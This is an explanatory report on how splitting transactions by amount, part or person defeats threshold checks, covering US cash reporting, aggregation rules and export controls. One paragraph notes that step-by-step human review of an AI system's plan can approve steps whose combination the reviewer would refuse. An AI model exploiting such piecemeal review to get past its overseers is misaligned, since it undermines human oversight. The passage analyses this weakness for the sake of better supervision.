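# How Splitting Defeats Threshold Checks: Cash Structuring, Nuclear Procurement and the Review of AI Plans

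## What threshold checks are and how splitting defeats them

A threshold check is a review that starts only when a single transaction, order or step exceeds a set amount or specification. Anything below the threshold goes through, usually without a closer look. Such checks are common where an authority has to monitor a large volume of mostly ordinary business. A company may require a second signature on purchases over a certain sum. The US government must notify Congress before it completes a foreign sale of major defence equipment worth $14 million or more, or $25 million for NATO members and a few other allies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

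Thresholds are useful mainly because they limit the number of reviews. Each review takes a qualified person's time and delays a customer, and the great majority of customers have done nothing wrong. A fixed threshold also takes little judgment to apply, so a clerk can use it on the first day, and customers can know in advance when to expect questions. This predictability also helps people who want to stay under the threshold, and they have repeatedly evaded such checks by dividing something prohibited or reportable into parts that each pass.

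### Cash reports and export licences

US cash reporting is based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which set no dollar threshold. The Treasury set one of $10,000 by regulation in 1972 and has not adjusted it for inflation since, as noted in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. A bank, casino or money transmitter must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a person's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The report identifies the person at the counter and anyone they are acting for, and is stored in a database that law enforcement agencies can search. Financial institutions must also file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect a crime. For banks and credit unions, the SAR threshold is $5,000, according to *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling by the Financial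 Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Act. *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds for both reports.

Export licensing rules start with what is being exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, keeps a control list of dual-use items, which are goods, programs or technologies with both civilian and weapons uses, such as advanced semiconductors and radars. Each entry has a classification number, a description and a reason for control, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the entry and the destination. The threshold is a technical specification, such as the one set by the Missile Technology Control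 Regime, an informal arrangement among 35 countries, for missiles able to carry a 500-kilogram warhead 300 kilometres or more. The regime asks its members for restraint over equipment that would help another country build such missiles. An item that falls under the US rules but matches no entry is labelled EAR99, according to *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Most EAR99 items need no licence, although a catch-all control can require one when the end use or the end user is a concern.

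Both systems handle too many cases to examine each one closely. By GAO's count, financial institutions filed roughly 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, or about 46,000 a day, for transactions above the reporting threshold alone. Each form has 57 fields. About 60 percent of the reports included a business, and grocery stores and petrol stations were among the common ones.

The filter is much tighter in export control. The Congressional Research Service found that items on the control list made up 13.7 percent of US exports by value in 2019, but exports that required a licence made up 0.4 percent, or $6.3 billion. The bureau reviewed 32,993 applications for tangible goods that year. It approved 85.2 percent, denied just over 1.1 percent and returned the rest without action because they were incomplete or needed no licence. Refusals were also rare in Britain, at 5 percent of 2,867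 decisions on standard licences in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Strategic export controls licensing statistics* (2025). Most of what reaches a licensing officer is acceptable, but a low refusal rate is weaker evidence of harmless trade than it appears, because exporters who know which end users the government will reject tend not to apply.

That review is already slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey of exporters by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56 percent of respondents put their average wait above 180 days, though only 31 firms gave substantive answers and nobody could verify them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the bureau's licensing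 arm had 218 positions in fiscal 2024, one more than in 2013, while the bureau described its workload as significantly larger. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review applications. Listed goods were worth some 34 times as much as licensed ones in 2019, a rough indication of how much more work it would take to license everything on the list. Licensing every export would take more still.

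### What the check can and cannot detect

A pure threshold check uses one fact about one transaction. The cash rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a report of "each deposit, withdrawal, exchange of currency" or other transfer that involves more than $10,000 in cash. If a customer deposits $9,900, the bank files nothing unless some other rule applies, and investigators who later search the database will find no trace of the deposit.

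A reviewer cannot learn much from a $9,900 deposit alone. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, warns against assuming that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is evading anything. It recommends checking the account's history and what else the bank knows about the customer. Small deposits can have innocent reasons; a shop owner may go to the bank several times a day, for instance, because the shop's insurance covers only a limited amount of cash on the premises. IRS's *Structuring* (2025), a chapter of the US tax agency's manual for its examiners, tells them to rule out such explanations. Such a shop owner's deposit can be identical, in every respect that the check measures, to a deposit by someone dividing up a large sum. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to look at the customer's other transactions and the reason for them.

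### Three ways of splitting

Splitting by amount divides one quantity into smaller quantities of the same thing, each under the threshold. FinCEN gives the standard example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on each of several days so that the bank will not report it. The bank does not have to add these deposits together for a currency transaction report (CTR), because it only has to combine deposits made on the same business day. The IRS manual describes deposits spread across several banks that exceed $10,000 in total, though no single bank has to file a report. The law calls this practice structuring and makes it an offence even when the money is honestly earned.

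In splitting by part, a buyer obtains the components of a controlled item separately, each of them ordinary on its own. Suppose a machine is on the control list but its motor, housing and control unit are not. A buyer who could not get a licence for the machine orders the three components from three suppliers. Each supplier checks the list, correctly finds no entry and ships an ordinary industrial product. The network of the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan acquired centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in much this way.

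Splitting by person spreads transactions over several people, firms or identities so that none of them reaches the threshold. Someone with $27,000 in cash might give three acquaintances $9,000 each to deposit. US banks must add together cash transactions that they know are on behalf of one person on the same day, so this works only while the bank does not know that the deposits are connected. The common name for it is smurfing, a word also used for groups who buy cold medicine in small lots for makers of illegal drugs. The legal definition of structuring, as quoted by FFIEC, covers smurfing because it includes a person who acts "alone, or in conjunction with, or on behalf of, other persons".

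An evader can combine these methods. If he has three trading companies each order a different component of a machine, he splits the purchase both by part and by person, and a reviewer who looks for repeat orders from one customer will find none.

### Why every part can pass while the whole fails

The flaw is easy to state exactly. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the sizes of n transactions and let T be the threshold. The check tests each one separately and flags transaction i when

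xᵢ > T.

But the harm depends on the total, S = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. If every xᵢ is at most T, then S is at most n × T. The check doesn't limit n, so it doesn't limit S.

If the threshold T is $10,000, a customer can avoid a report on $27,000 by making three deposits of $9,000. If T is lowered to $5,000, the customer can still avoid a report by making six deposits of $4,500. Having to make twice as many deposits makes evasion more laborious and perhaps more conspicuous, but the lower threshold also exposes honest customers to reports on every deposit between $5,000 and $10,000.

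The reviewer can fix this fault by keeping a running total and comparing that with T. The total is 9 after the first deposit and 18 after the second, so the second deposit triggers the check. This requires someone to record the transactions below the threshold, which is the work the threshold was meant to save, and to know which transactions belong together. Splitting the deposits among three people hides that connection. Under three names, the running totals are 9, 9 and 9, and every deposit passes. If the reviewer can find out that the three depositors act for one owner, the total is 27 and the check works.

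A running total can miss harm that depends on which items are combined. Suppose that components A and B are harmless separately, in any quantity, but dangerous together. A reviewer gives each A a score of a and each B a score of b, and flags any buyer whose scores add up to more than T. One factory has a legitimate need for two of A, and another for two of B. For both to pass, 2a and 2b must each be no greater than T. Then a + b is also no greater than T, so a buyer who takes one of each passes too. If T = 10, the highest scores that let both factories pass are 5 and 5, and the dangerous pair adds up to exactly 10, which does not exceed the threshold. Raising either score would flag the pair, but it would also flag one of the factories.

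So no choice of scores separates the dangerous order from the harmless ones, even with good records and a well-placed threshold. The reviewer needs a rule about the combination itself, such as flagging any buyer who obtains both A and B. Someone must first work out which combinations are dangerous, and the number of candidates grows quickly. A hundred ordinary products form 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, nearly all of them harmless. Even a correct rule only justifies questioning the buyer, since some buyers will have a good reason to own both components. A regulator may still use a crude score as an early warning and tolerate the false alarms, but the score won't solve the problem of splitting as cleanly as a running total does for cash.

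Splitting also matters to researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems. An AI system may propose a plan that is too long or too technical for a person to judge as a whole, and an obvious response is to have the person approve or refuse each step separately. The reviewer is then in much the same position as the supplier of the motor, because each step may be acceptable while the steps together do something the reviewer would have refused. This could happen without any intention to evade, simply because the plan was split up for review. The steps of a plan also tend to combine like the parts of a machine more than they add up like cash, so adding them up is likely to help less than adding up cash transactions does in a bank.

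Anyone who runs a threshold check has to decide where to set the threshold, which transactions to add together, and how to tell deliberate evasion from innocent habit. To catch splitting by part, the regulator also has to control unlisted items and pool the records of sellers who each see only part of the purchase. Finally, the regulator has to find out whether the check works, for example by sending in its own buyers.

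## Choosing the threshold and paying for the reports

Nobody recorded why the US Treasury chose $10,000 as the threshold for cash reports in 1972. FinCEN officials told GAO that it was unclear whether anyone had done a formal analysis. The figure may come from a 1945 wartime rule that made banks report cash transactions over $10,000 every month unless the bank judged them legitimate. The Treasury gave no reason for the figure in that rule either.

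In 1972, $10,000 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, so inflation has cut the threshold's real value by 86 percent. Financial institutions filed 12.9 million CTRs in fiscal 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. Inflation probably explains part of the increase, and better software for adding up a customer's transactions may explain some of the rest. GAO calculated that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have reduced filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. A threshold set in money needs a rule for adjusting it, or it will cover more and more ordinary transactions.

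### Who uses the reports

GAO studied what happens to the reports after banks file them. It matched FinCEN's data on the roughly 167 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 with records of which ones investigators had opened. It also interviewed 13 banks and credit unions and surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database; 60 percent of the agencies replied.

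Over the ten years, agencies opened or downloaded about 5.4 percent of the reports through FinCEN's main portal. Some large agencies also copy the data into their own systems. GAO included those systems only in its count for fiscal 2023, when agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the decade's reports through the portal and their own systems combined.

These rates are a rough measure of use and can overstate or understate it. A user can download up to 5,000 reports at once and read none of them. But the portal also shows some details on its search screen without recording that anyone saw them, and an investigator who downloads a report and passes it to ten colleagues counts once. The rates also leave out intelligence agencies, and they don't measure whether a report helped to solve a case. Few agencies track that, but the criminal investigation arm of the IRS does. About 35 of its cases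 a year began with a CTR in fiscal years 2020 to 2022.

In the survey, 96 percent of agencies said they had used CTRs in the previous three years, and 91 percent called them important. These figures are compatible with a low access rate because investigators mostly use the reports as an archive, searching for a suspect's name and opening whatever comes up. The archive can be valuable even if most of it is never read, as long as nobody can tell in advance which reports will be needed.

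The type of business involved gives some indication of whether agencies will use a report. Agencies accessed 9.8 percent of recent reports from money services businesses, such as money transmitters, in fiscal 2023, but only 1.5 percent of the decade's reports involving petrol stations. The size of the transaction is a weaker guide. Agencies accessed 3.4 percent of reports over $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below. GAO estimated that a $20,000 threshold would have reduced filings by 65 percent in fiscal 2023, but reports of $20,000 or less also made up more than half of those that agencies accessed that year. A higher threshold would therefore remove used and unused reports in fairly similar proportions.

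Exempting low-risk businesses would be more precise, and GAO recommended that FinCEN consider either approach. Banks can already exempt some customers, but large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the report. FinCEN agreed, but was still analysing the matter when GAO last updated the recommendation's status in 2025.

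### What the reports cost

FinCEN estimated that a CTR takes about 8 minutes to file and that all the reports filed in 2019 cost $54.7 million. GAO calculated that this came to about $3.40 a report, or $3.70 using FinCEN's updated 2024 estimate. Three of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed thought the official figures were reasonable. Others put the cost at $10 to $81 a report, and many said FinCEN had left out manual review. One said the branch manager's check alone could take 45 minutes.

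The disagreement matters a good deal when multiplied by 20.9 million reports:

| Cost per report | Total for fiscal 2023 | Saving from 65 percent fewer reports | Cost per report opened, if 5.4 percent are |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.40 | $71 million | $46 million | $63 |
| $10 | $209 million | $136 million | $185 |
| $81 | $1.69 billion | $1.10 billion | $1,500 |

The bottom row is almost certainly too high for the country as a whole. Three large banks file nearly 30 percent of all CTRs, and FinCEN found that fully automated filers bear a much smaller burden per report than others. The savings are also upper estimates, since a bank would still have to run the software that detects large transactions. Whether a report that somebody opens is worth $63 or $185 depends on what the investigator learns from it, and hardly anyone has measured that.

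### The dispute over raising the threshold

The American Bankers Association (ABA) complains that 20 million reports a year divert resources from investigating real threats, and it wants a threshold of at least $30,000. ICBA (2025), which represents community banks, asked the Treasury for the same threshold and said that the current ones capture far more transactions than intended.

Most investigators disagree. In GAO's survey, 76 percent of agencies said a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. IRS investigators expected to lose leads. Homeland Security investigators feared it would become harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold, which matters in prosecuting people for evading it.

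Many agencies also value an effect of CTRs that access rates don't measure. Criminals change their behaviour to avoid the reports, which may attract attention in other ways, for example when a string of deposits leads the bank to file a SAR. Banks file some SARs only because customers try to avoid a CTR. This helps to explain why 75 percent of agencies said that abolishing CTRs and relying on SARs would hurt them, even though about 90 percent said they could have used SARs in place of CTRs in their recent work, most of them about as efficiently.

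Both sides' answers need some discounting, because banks pay for the reports and agencies use them for free. Agencies have little reason to want fewer reports, and 52 percent said they would benefit from an even lower threshold. A bank that counts only its own expenses will prefer a higher one. The survey would have revealed more if it had asked agencies what they would give up to keep the reports between $10,000 and $20,000.

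It is also easier to estimate the effect of raising the threshold than of lowering it. FinCEN can estimate what a higher threshold would do by excluding the smaller reports in its own records and seeing what remains. It has no comparable record of transactions below $10,000, so it cannot estimate in the same way what a lower threshold would add. Someone setting up a new check may do better to start with a low threshold for a trial period and raise it once they can tell from the records which reports nobody needs.

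### Why lowering the threshold does not end splitting

The real value of the US threshold has been falling since 1972, and people still split transactions to stay under it. Financial institutions filed more than 500,000 suspicious activity reports about this in 2023.

FinCEN has also tried a much lower threshold in one region. In March 2025 it issued a geographic targeting order, which imposes extra reporting duties on businesses in a named area for a limited time. The order required money services businesses in parts of the south-western border region to report cash transactions above $200, and FinCEN later raised that threshold to $1,000. The current order runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026). It requires businesses in certain ZIP codes in five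 Texas and three New Mexico counties to file a CTR for cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000 and keep the records for five years. Some Texas businesses are exempt because a court has barred FinCEN from enforcing the March 2025 order against them.

A lower threshold makes splitting more expensive. The customer with $27,000 needs three deposits to stay under $10,000, 30 deposits of $900 to stay under $1,000, and 150 deposits of $180 to stay under $200. If each visit costs $20 in time and travel, the expense rises from 0.2 percent of the money to 2.2 percent and then to 11 percent. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) collects estimates that professional launderers charge 5 to 15 percent. On these assumptions, splitting costs less than hiring a professional when the threshold is $1,000, but could cost as much when it is $200.

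But this calculation holds only if he keeps using the same businesses. The order does not apply to banks or to money services businesses in other ZIP codes, and he can split the visits among several people. An honest customer who sends $300 to relatives has no reason to do any of this, so a $200 threshold produces a report on every payment of that kind.

In November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan for a similar reduction, from $3,000 to $250, in the threshold for keeping records of some cross-border transfers, as reported in EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).

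### How more reports can carry less information

Extra reports cost money and can make the useful ones harder to find. Takáts built a mathematical model of this problem, which he called "crying wolf". The model concerns SARs, where the bank has to judge whether a transaction is suspicious.

The model has two players, a bank and the government, and a transfer that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer. If it does, it receives a signal, high or low, that is usually right. It then decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. The bank pays no penalty for reporting an innocent customer.

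Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and the signal is right 80 percent of the time. The signal will then be high for 80 laundering transfers and 180 innocent ones, and low for 20 laundering transfers and 720 innocent ones. If the bank reports only the transfers with a high signal, a reported transfer has a 31 percent chance of being laundering and an unreported one has a 2.7 percent chance.

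In the model, the government's best effort on a transfer is proportional to the chance that the transfer is laundering. If its probability of uncovering the truth about a transfer is twice that chance, the probability is 62 percent for reported transfers and 5.4 percent for the rest. The government will then uncover the truth about 200 transfers in all and catch about 50 of the 100 launderers.

When the bank sees a low signal, the chance that the transfer is laundering and that the government finds out is 2.7 percent of 5.4 percent, or about 1 in 685. If a report costs $10, the bank saves money by staying silent as long as the fine is below about $6,850. With a larger fine, it is cheaper to report every low-signal transfer too. The bank then reports all 1,000 transfers, and the government learns nothing from the reports. It treats every transfer as having a 10 percent chance of being laundering,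 again finds out the truth about 200 of them, and catches only 20 launderers.

A fine that is too small also fails, because the bank won't monitor. If monitoring costs $5 a transfer, the fine has to be at least about $1,760. Prosecutions therefore increase as the fine rises from zero, and later fall back to where they started. Takáts called this pattern the "Information Laffer curve".

If reports become too cheap, no fine can make a bank both monitor and report selectively. If software cut the cost of a report to $1 while monitoring still cost $5, the fine would have to exceed about $1,220 to make the bank monitor, but any fine above about $685 would make a bank that monitors report everything. Takáts therefore proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole.

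Takáts offers suggestive evidence for the model. In the United States, fines and SARs both rose steeply from the mid-1990s, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But these are national totals, and prosecutions may have fallen for other reasons, such as a shift in prosecutors' priorities after the attacks of September 2001. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) made a more careful comparison, using confidential supervisory data to compare changes in Italian banks' reporting before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with the model, which predicts that stricter enforcement improves reporting up to a point, and it suggests that Italian banks had not passed that point.

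The model applies less directly to CTRs. A bank files them by rule, without judging whether the customer is suspicious, and investigators search them when they already have a name. An unnecessary CTR mostly wastes the bank's time, whereas an unnecessary SAR may take up an investigator's. The danger of crying wolf is greatest where someone has to read every report as it arrives and decide what to do about it. Such a reviewer should take into account that each extra alert leaves less attention for the others.

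### Pressure for a higher threshold in 2026

In October 2025 nine US senators introduced the Streamline Act, which would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). In March 2026 a House committee sent a House bill to raise the thresholds, *H. R. 1799* (2026), to the full House. The bill's sponsor, Republican Barry Loudermilk, and Democrat Darren Soto also proposed a $30,000 threshold as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to America's Credit Unions' *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*.

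FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes but left the thresholds out. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote in June that they were "deeply disappointed" by the omission. They put the cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion a year, according to a summary of their letter by Orrick (2026). Even at $81 each, CTRs account for less than 3 percent of that, so raising the CTR threshold would reduce the total only slightly.

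Lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, on the subject in July (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*), and Gacki replied that the Treasury might act. Treasury Secretary Bessent told lawmakers in September about increases that, according to PYMNTS, would depend on how long a bank had known the customer.

If the threshold were $30,000, the person with $27,000 in cash would no longer need to split it. Tying the threshold to how long a customer has been with the bank would limit that effect to established customers, whose habits the bank knows best. But it would also help anyone who splits cash among several people, since each helper with a long history at the bank could deposit more before the bank had to file a report.

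## Adding related transactions together

To make splitting by amount harder, the US Treasury issued a rule in 1987 that requires banks to add certain transactions together before comparing the total with the threshold.

### The US rule of 1987

Instructions on the report form already required institutions to combine same-day transactions that they were aware of. In 1986 the Treasury proposed writing this requirement into the regulations. It received more than 300 comments on its package of changes, most of which expressed concern about this one requirement. The final rule took effect in May 1987. The Treasury's explanation appears in *Treasury Department Adopts Changes to the Requirements Concerning Financial Recordkeeping and Reporting* (1987), a notice from FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers.

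Under the current rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank combines cash transactions from all its domestic branches, so a customer gains nothing by visiting two branches of the same bank. It groups the transactions by business day, meaning the day on which it routinely posts a transaction to the customer's account. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day. If a shop puts its takings in the night safe on Saturday and again on Sunday, the bank treats both deposits as Monday's.

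The bank adds up cash coming in and cash going out separately. A customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day has not exceeded $10,000 in either direction, so no report is due. The bank also may not subtract one total from the other, according to FinCEN guidance (2019). If a customer deposits $12,000 and withdraws $5,000, the bank must report the deposit.

Finally, the bank asks which transactions were "by or on behalf of" the same person. It has to combine them only if it "has knowledge" of the connection. The Treasury's draft had read "is aware", and many commenters asked what that meant and whether they would have to buy new computer systems. The Treasury changed the wording and explained that an institution's knowledge includes what its partners, directors, officers and employees know and what its existing systems can work out. It did not require anyone to buy a better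 system, but it urged institutions considering a new one to check whether it could add up transactions. An institution that suspects structuring and deliberately avoids asking questions also counts as having knowledge.

This definition kept the rule inexpensive to follow, but it also meant that a bank with good software had more to report than a bank with poor software and the same customers. A regulator who wants equal treatment has to specify which records every institution must keep, and the expense will be hardest on small institutions. The corresponding rule for casinos, § 1021.313 of the Code of Federal Regulations, adds together transactions from the same gaming day, and it treats what employees learn by examining the casino's books, records and logs as part of the casino's knowledge.

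### Whom to add by

The person at the counter, called the conductor in the US rules, may be depositing someone else's money. The rule therefore requires a total for each conductor and a total for each beneficiary. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in his own account and, later that day, $6,000 in his employer's. The money has two owners, but the bank must file a report because the same man deposited all $11,000. In an example from the 2019 guidance, Tom Doe deposits $6,000 in his account and Jane Smith deposits $5,000 in the same account. Neither of them handled more than $10,000, but the bank must file a report because all $11,000 was for Tom Doe.

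The beneficiary's total and the conductor's total detect different kinds of splitting. Suppose the person with $27,000 in cash has three acquaintances deposit $9,000 each in his account on the same day. The beneficiary's total is $27,000, and the bank can calculate it without knowing who came to the counter. If he personally deposits $9,000 in each of their accounts, only the conductor's total exceeds the $10,000 threshold, and the bank has to know that the same man made all three deposits. If the acquaintances each deposit $9,000 in their own accounts, neither total exceeds the threshold unless the bank knows that they are acting for him.

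Under FinCEN's 2012 guidance, a bank should presume that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, even if they have the same owner. The bank can set this presumption aside if the businesses are not really independent, for example because they share staff and an address, or because one repeatedly pays the other's expenses. The bank judges their independence from information it obtains in the ordinary course of business, and FinCEN offers no universal test. In one of FinCEN's examples, a bank knows that Company A and Company B have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds. When an employee of A deposits $6,000 and an employee of B deposits $5,000 on the same day, the bank should file one report for $11,000. If the bank had judged the companies independent, it should not have combined the deposits.

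The presumption protects an owner of several genuine businesses from reports on ordinary takings. But an owner can also gain another identity under the rule by forming another company, at least until someone at the bank notices that the companies are run as one.

### How much can still pass

A reviewer can calculate how much an aggregation rule could miss. Suppose the rule allows each identity to move up to T in each window without a report. If one owner uses K identities that the reviewer cannot connect, over n windows, the most that can pass is

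K × n × T.

An identity is anything the reviewer keeps a separate total for. A person who uses two banks has two identities, because the US rule adds together transactions at a bank's branches but not transactions at different banks. Each identity can move at most T in one window, so K identities can move at most K × T, or n × K × T over n windows.

Suppose three people secretly act for one owner and each deposits cash at the same two banks for 20 business days. They have six identities between them, one for each person at each bank. With a limit of $10,000 per identity per business day, the most they could deposit without exceeding it is 6 × 20 × $10,000, or $1.2 million. The table shows how this maximum would change with a longer window or better identification.

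| What the reviewer can connect | One-day window (n = 20) | Five-day window (n = 4) | Twenty-day window (n = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: three people at two banks (K = 6) | $1,200,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 |
| Each person's deposits at both banks (K = 3) | $600,000 | $120,000 | $30,000 |
| All three people to the owner (K = 1) | $200,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |

A longer window slows the owner down. With three identities, moving $600,000 takes 20 business days under a one-day window and 100 under a five-day window. But the owner can offset the delay by recruiting more people, so a regulator who lengthens the window without improving identification may just see more names.

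These ceilings apply to an aggregation rule used alone. US banks must also look for suspicious patterns across several days. FinCEN sets no fixed period for this monitoring and told banks in 2005 that it should depend on their products, locations and customers. A customer can easily work out how to stay under the daily total but cannot be sure how far back the bank will look.

Lengthening the window while keeping the same limit is much like lowering the threshold. A limit of $10,000 over five business days averages $2,000 a day. A café that deposits $2,500 every day would never exceed the present daily limit, but it would exceed the five-day limit every week and a $2,000 daily limit every day.

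The two changes differ for customers who rarely use cash. Someone who sells a car and deposits $9,000 would stay within the five-day limit but exceed the $2,000 daily one, although both limits allow the same total over a month. A longer window therefore allows larger occasional deposits for the same ceiling. If the regulator tried to spare the café by raising the five-day limit to $50,000, the ceiling would return to its original level, and a single deposit of $40,000 would pass.

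The window's starting point also matters. With fixed windows, a customer can move the full limit at the end of one window and again at the start of the next, so twice the limit can pass in a short time. A rolling window prevents this because each new transaction is added to those from the same number of preceding days. This takes more calculation, which is easy for a computer but considerable work for a clerk with a ledger.

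### How the rule works in practice

Many of the financial institution representatives GAO interviewed said that a key difficulty was adding up transactions by conductor, the person who carries out the transaction. The conductor is often not a customer of the bank, as when an employee deposits a shop's takings. The bank must either take that person's details at the time or find them out later, and at the first deposit it cannot know whether there will be a second.

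Banks differ on when to record the identity of the person carrying out a cash transaction. Some do so for every transaction, some start at a low amount such as $500, and others do so only above $10,000. A large bank that starts at $500 said it did so to comply with its reading of the aggregation rule, and that it often collected information it never needed. Three other large banks read the same rule and guidance differently and don't collect this information for transactions below $10,000.

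FinCEN's guidance gives the second reading some support. A bank can tick a box on the report instead of naming the people who carried out the transactions if it identified none of them, every transaction was below the threshold and at least one took place with a teller. But a bank that doesn't record who makes small deposits can add up one person's deposits only if an employee happens to recognise that person.

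The amount at which a bank starts to record identities is in effect another threshold. A bank that starts at $500 could miss a conductor who made 21 deposits of $499 into various accounts, for a total of $10,479, though 21 visits in a day would probably attract attention. A bank that starts above $10,000 could miss two deposits of $6,000. An aggregation rule should therefore also specify the smallest transaction for which the reviewer must record an identity. The US rule leaves this to each bank, so the same two deposits can lead to a report at one bank but not at another.

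Representatives of two banks suggested adding up transactions only by beneficiary, who is usually a customer the bank has already identified. This would save tellers a good deal of work, but banks would no longer report a man who deposited $5,000 for himself and $6,000 for his employer, or a courier who deposited $9,000 into each of several people's accounts. Losing the report on the courier may matter more. FinCEN told GAO that it was asking interested parties how useful each kind of total was. Data on how many reports depend solely on the total for the person conducting the transactions, and how often investigators open those reports, would help settle whether to change the rule.

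Aggregation can also put too many transactions in one report. One large bank told GAO that it splits reports with more than 750 parties by region to fit in all the transaction details. Officials from the federal customs and border agency and from a federal centre that pools data on organised crime said large consolidated reports may combine unrelated transactions and make it hard to trace the money. Over half of the state and local agencies GAO interviewed also said large aggregated reports could be difficult to review and were not necessarily useful.

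Such reports are rare. About 98 percent of the CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 named one to five parties, and only 5,042 named more than 500. Investigators opened 95 percent of those large reports through FinCEN's portal, compared with 5 percent of the reports with up to five parties. The higher rate may not mean that the large reports are more valuable, because, as GAO cautioned, a report with more names will match more searches. As a rough illustration, if each name had an independent 0.6 percent chance of leading someone to open the report, a report with 500 names would have a 95 percent chance of being opened, even if none of the names was of particular interest.

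The rule does catch some people who try to avoid it. Drug Enforcement Administration officials told GAO that most drug sellers try to stay below $10,000 but may inadvertently create patterns that lead to an aggregated CTR or a SAR. GAO did not count how often this happens. It recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the aggregation requirements. FinCEN agreed again in a June 2025 letter, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. The ABA also wants FinCEN to reform these requirements.

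### Linked transactions without a fixed window

The US rule for banks is precise about time, which makes it easy to apply and easy to plan around. Other rules define the connection between transactions more broadly and leave the period open. The international standard on money laundering, set by the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2012), covers a large transaction carried out in several operations that appear to be linked, even if they take place on different days. FATF leaves countries to adapt the standard to their own circumstances.

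A new European Union regulation will apply from 10 July 2027, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS*. It defines linked transactions as two or more with an identical or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics, "over a specific period", but does not fix the length of that period. If the linked transactions together reach a threshold, the business must carry out checks on the customer, such as verifying their identity. For customers without a continuing relationship, the threshold is generally €10,000, but it is €3,000 for cash, €2,000 for gambling and €1,000 for many transfers of funds.

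The EU's anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, has the task of making the definition usable. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026) proposes criteria for a business to consider. For some of these, the business need only use information that it has or should have, and need not question customers just to find out whether their transactions are linked. This standard is slightly stricter than the US Treasury's in 1987, because "should have" means a business cannot excuse itself by failing to look at records it was required to keep.

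This is circular, because a currency exchange office links two exchanges to decide whether it must identify the customer, but it can't link them without knowing that the same person made both. The draft notes that a business's internal procedures could include identifying customers for this purpose. This is much the same as what the US banks that take names from $500 upwards do, and it burdens honest customers in the same way.

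In *EBF feedback on the AMLA Draft Regulatory Technical Standard on business relationships* (2026), the European Banking Federation, a trade association for European banks, complained of "significant legal and operational uncertainty" and asked that the criteria serve as risk indicators, not automatic triggers. The draft partly meets this request, because meeting a criterion does not automatically make transactions linked. But transactions can also be linked when they meet none of the criteria, so a bank can follow the list and still be wrong. This uncertainty makes the rule harder to evade, but also makes it harder for an honest bank to show that it has complied.

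A rule can have a long window without this vagueness if something other than the customer's identity links the payments. US businesses outside the financial sector, such as car dealers, must also report large cash receipts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.330* (2013), they add up instalments paid towards one purchase, or two or more related purchases, for a year after the first payment. A dealer can do this easily because the sales contract shows which payments belong together, whereas a bank has no such document for a month of cash deposits.

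### Bans on splitting orders and purchases

Some regulators prohibit splitting itself, with or without a numerical cap. The US export rules combine a cap and a ban on splitting in their exception for shipments of limited value, known as LVS. It lets an exporter send certain controlled goods to many countries without a licence if the order is worth no more than a set amount, which depends on the goods' entry on the control list. An exporter may not present a larger order as several small ones, or divide it among shipments so that it appears to qualify. An order within the limit may still travel in several shipments.

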